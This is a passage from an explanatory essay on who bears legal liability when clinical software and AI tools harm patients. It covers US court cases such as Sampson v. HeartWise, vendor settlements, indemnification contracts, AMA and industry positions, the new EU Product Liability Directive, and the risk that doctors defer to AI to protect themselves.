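Courts have rarely had the chance to show whether they share these reactions. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed the case law for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 and found only 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to software, most of it not AI. In the medical cases, the software was used to manage care or resources, advise a physician, or run a device that malfunctioned.

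In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a Washington State appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of a heart monitor whose software fault had let a catheter overheat and burn a patient's heart. The monitor had injured the patient directly, so no one had to decide whether a doctor should have rejected its advice.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama decided a case closer to the thyroid example, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (FindLaw). Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart screening because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff ran tests and sent the data to HeartWise, a Texas company, whose employees entered it into software. The software compared the results with fixed protocols and labelled each "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before the company sent it back.

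The report listed the ultrasound of Sampson's left ventricle as normal. It also listed his heart tracing as normal, as interpreted by the clinic. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. His mother testified that the nurse practitioner gave him, in substance, a clean bill of health. Sampson died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by a congenital condition.

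HeartWise told the court that its program was for screening, not diagnosis, and that the clinic had full discretion over treatment. But it had told patients in a brochure that the assessment eliminated "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to the doctors. The trial judge ended every claim without a trial, but the Supreme Court sent the negligence claims against the doctors and their clinic back to the lower court.

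The program used fixed rules, not machine learning, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI. But an AI developer could make the same argument, which gets stronger the more firmly its contract requires a doctor to review each output.

Two public settlements concern clinical software, though neither compensated an injured patient. In 2020 Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, agreed to pay $145 million over alerts it had built in return for payments from an opioid manufacturer. Doctors who saw the alerts had no way to find out why they were there. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, whose language model summarises hospital charts, settled with the Texas attorney general over the hallucination rate it had advertised, and paid no penalty.

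More patients may have been harmed than the few published decisions suggest. Most malpractice claims end without a trial, often in confidential settlements, and patients may never learn that software influenced their care. Cases also take years. Sampson died in 2015, and the court decided his widow's appeal almost eight years later. Courts may not rule on the language models hospitals use now until those models are obsolete.

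### Contracts that shift the cost

A contract can also decide who ultimately pays. Under an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses. If a jury awards a patient $2 million and divides it equally between the hospital and the developer, a clause in the developer's favour would make the hospital reimburse the developer's $1 million share. The developer would then have less financial reason to fix faults in the software, and the hospital would have more reason to check for them but no power to fix them.

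The AMA has criticised vendors' indemnification clauses in a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). A large hospital group may be able to negotiate a better clause, but a small rural hospital probably can't. Individual doctors usually have no part in the negotiation, even though the contract may give the developer a defence that leaves the doctors as the main target of a lawsuit.

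*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual model of decision support reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI but leaves her legally accountable for the decision.

### Who providers and developers think should pay

Vaidya reported that provider groups asked FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument for testing and monitoring, since the developer can inspect the model and compare results across hospitals. It is weaker for local errors, such as a hospital's mistake in connecting its laboratory data to the model.

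*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA also argues physicians should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA would hold an organisation responsible for harmful errors by a product it requires doctors to use.

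In one of the AMA's examples, an AI tool makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. Shielding the physician from liability seems fair in that case, but whom the law would protect depends largely on what using the tool "as intended" means. If the developer intends physicians to review every output carefully, the law would mostly protect those who had already met the standard of care. If physicians need only use the tool for the right kind of patient, it could also protect one who approved the recommendation without reading it.

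Protecting physicians from liability could leave patients worse off unless lawmakers also made it easier to sue developers. In Sampson's case, the developer avoided liability because the doctors had the final decision. If the doctors had also been immune, the family might have had nobody to sue. Requiring companies to carry insurance would ensure that they could pay a judgment, but patients would still have to win in court. The AMA's position is also awkward because it would have physicians oversee AI without being liable when that oversight fails.

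Developers' published replies deal mainly with regulation. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, a device makers' group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In an earlier round of comments, hospitals and medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring. The device lobby group MDMA replied that models that do not change after release may carry lower risk and need no monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. That argument overlooks drift, which also affects unchanged models.

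Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be true of AI in general, but the Alabama decision was the opposite, and there are too few medical cases to establish a trend.

### The new European directive

European law removes some of the obstacles that American patients face. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for its full protection. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so two hospitals using similar software could face different rules depending on when the developer released it.

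The directive explicitly covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm, but she does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Courts can help with that proof in several ways:

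- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses.
- It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

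A developer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. It can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence.

Two provisions are relevant to physician review. A developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it cannot reduce what it owes her because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from whoever made the mistake. If a defective thyroid tool and an endocrinologist who carelessly missed its error together caused an unnecessary operation, the patient could claim full compensation from the developer.

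The patient would still have to show that the tool was defective, and one false alarm would not be enough. The directive also does not cover a doctor's own negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Better review or defensive agreement

In theory, the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful. A doctor who may have to explain a decision in court has a reason to open the scan, check the blood results and record what she found. This should help her catch errors that take only ordinary effort to find, such as a summary that mentions a drug the patient never took.

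But the threat of liability can also encourage doctors to agree with the AI. The juror experiments suggest that a doctor who makes a mistake after rejecting correct AI advice will look worse to jurors than one who makes the same mistake without AI. Under the state medical boards' policy, she should also record why she departed from a recommendation, though she should record her reason for following one too. If she has little time and cannot tell whether the AI is right, agreeing may seem safer.

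*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, found that participants were wary of the legal risk when their assessment did not match the AI's. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Like the endocrinologist, a psychiatrist may have to decide whether to act on a tool's warning that a patient is suicidal after she has talked to the patient and judged the risk to be low.

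Takahashi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, warns that juries may penalise physicians whether they accept or overrule an AI recommendation, and suggests that the most prudent use of AI may be to confirm a decision already made. That would limit the legal risk only when the AI agrees with the physician. If it disagrees, the physician must decide again, with the AI's warning now on record. Physicians who want to avoid such records might stop consulting the AI in difficult cases, where a second opinion could help most.

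None of these studies measured whether liability changes how well doctors review AI. The experiments tested jurors, and the interviews recorded what doctors feared. Researchers could tell some doctors that courts tend to blame those who override AI, tell others that courts examine how carefully doctors checked the AI's advice, and then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. If the first group accepted more of the wrong advice, that would be evidence that doctors agree with AI to protect themselves from liability.

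Courts could reduce the pressure to agree with the tool by focusing on how the doctor reached the decision. An endocrinologist who examined the nodule, considered the flag and gave a sound medical reason for rejecting it has done what review requires, even if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The jury should also hear how often the tool's flags are wrong, how many the doctor had to review that day and how long she had for each. Hospitals control the last two, and would have more reason to reduce flags or add staff if they had to pay when an impossible workload led a doctor to miss an error.
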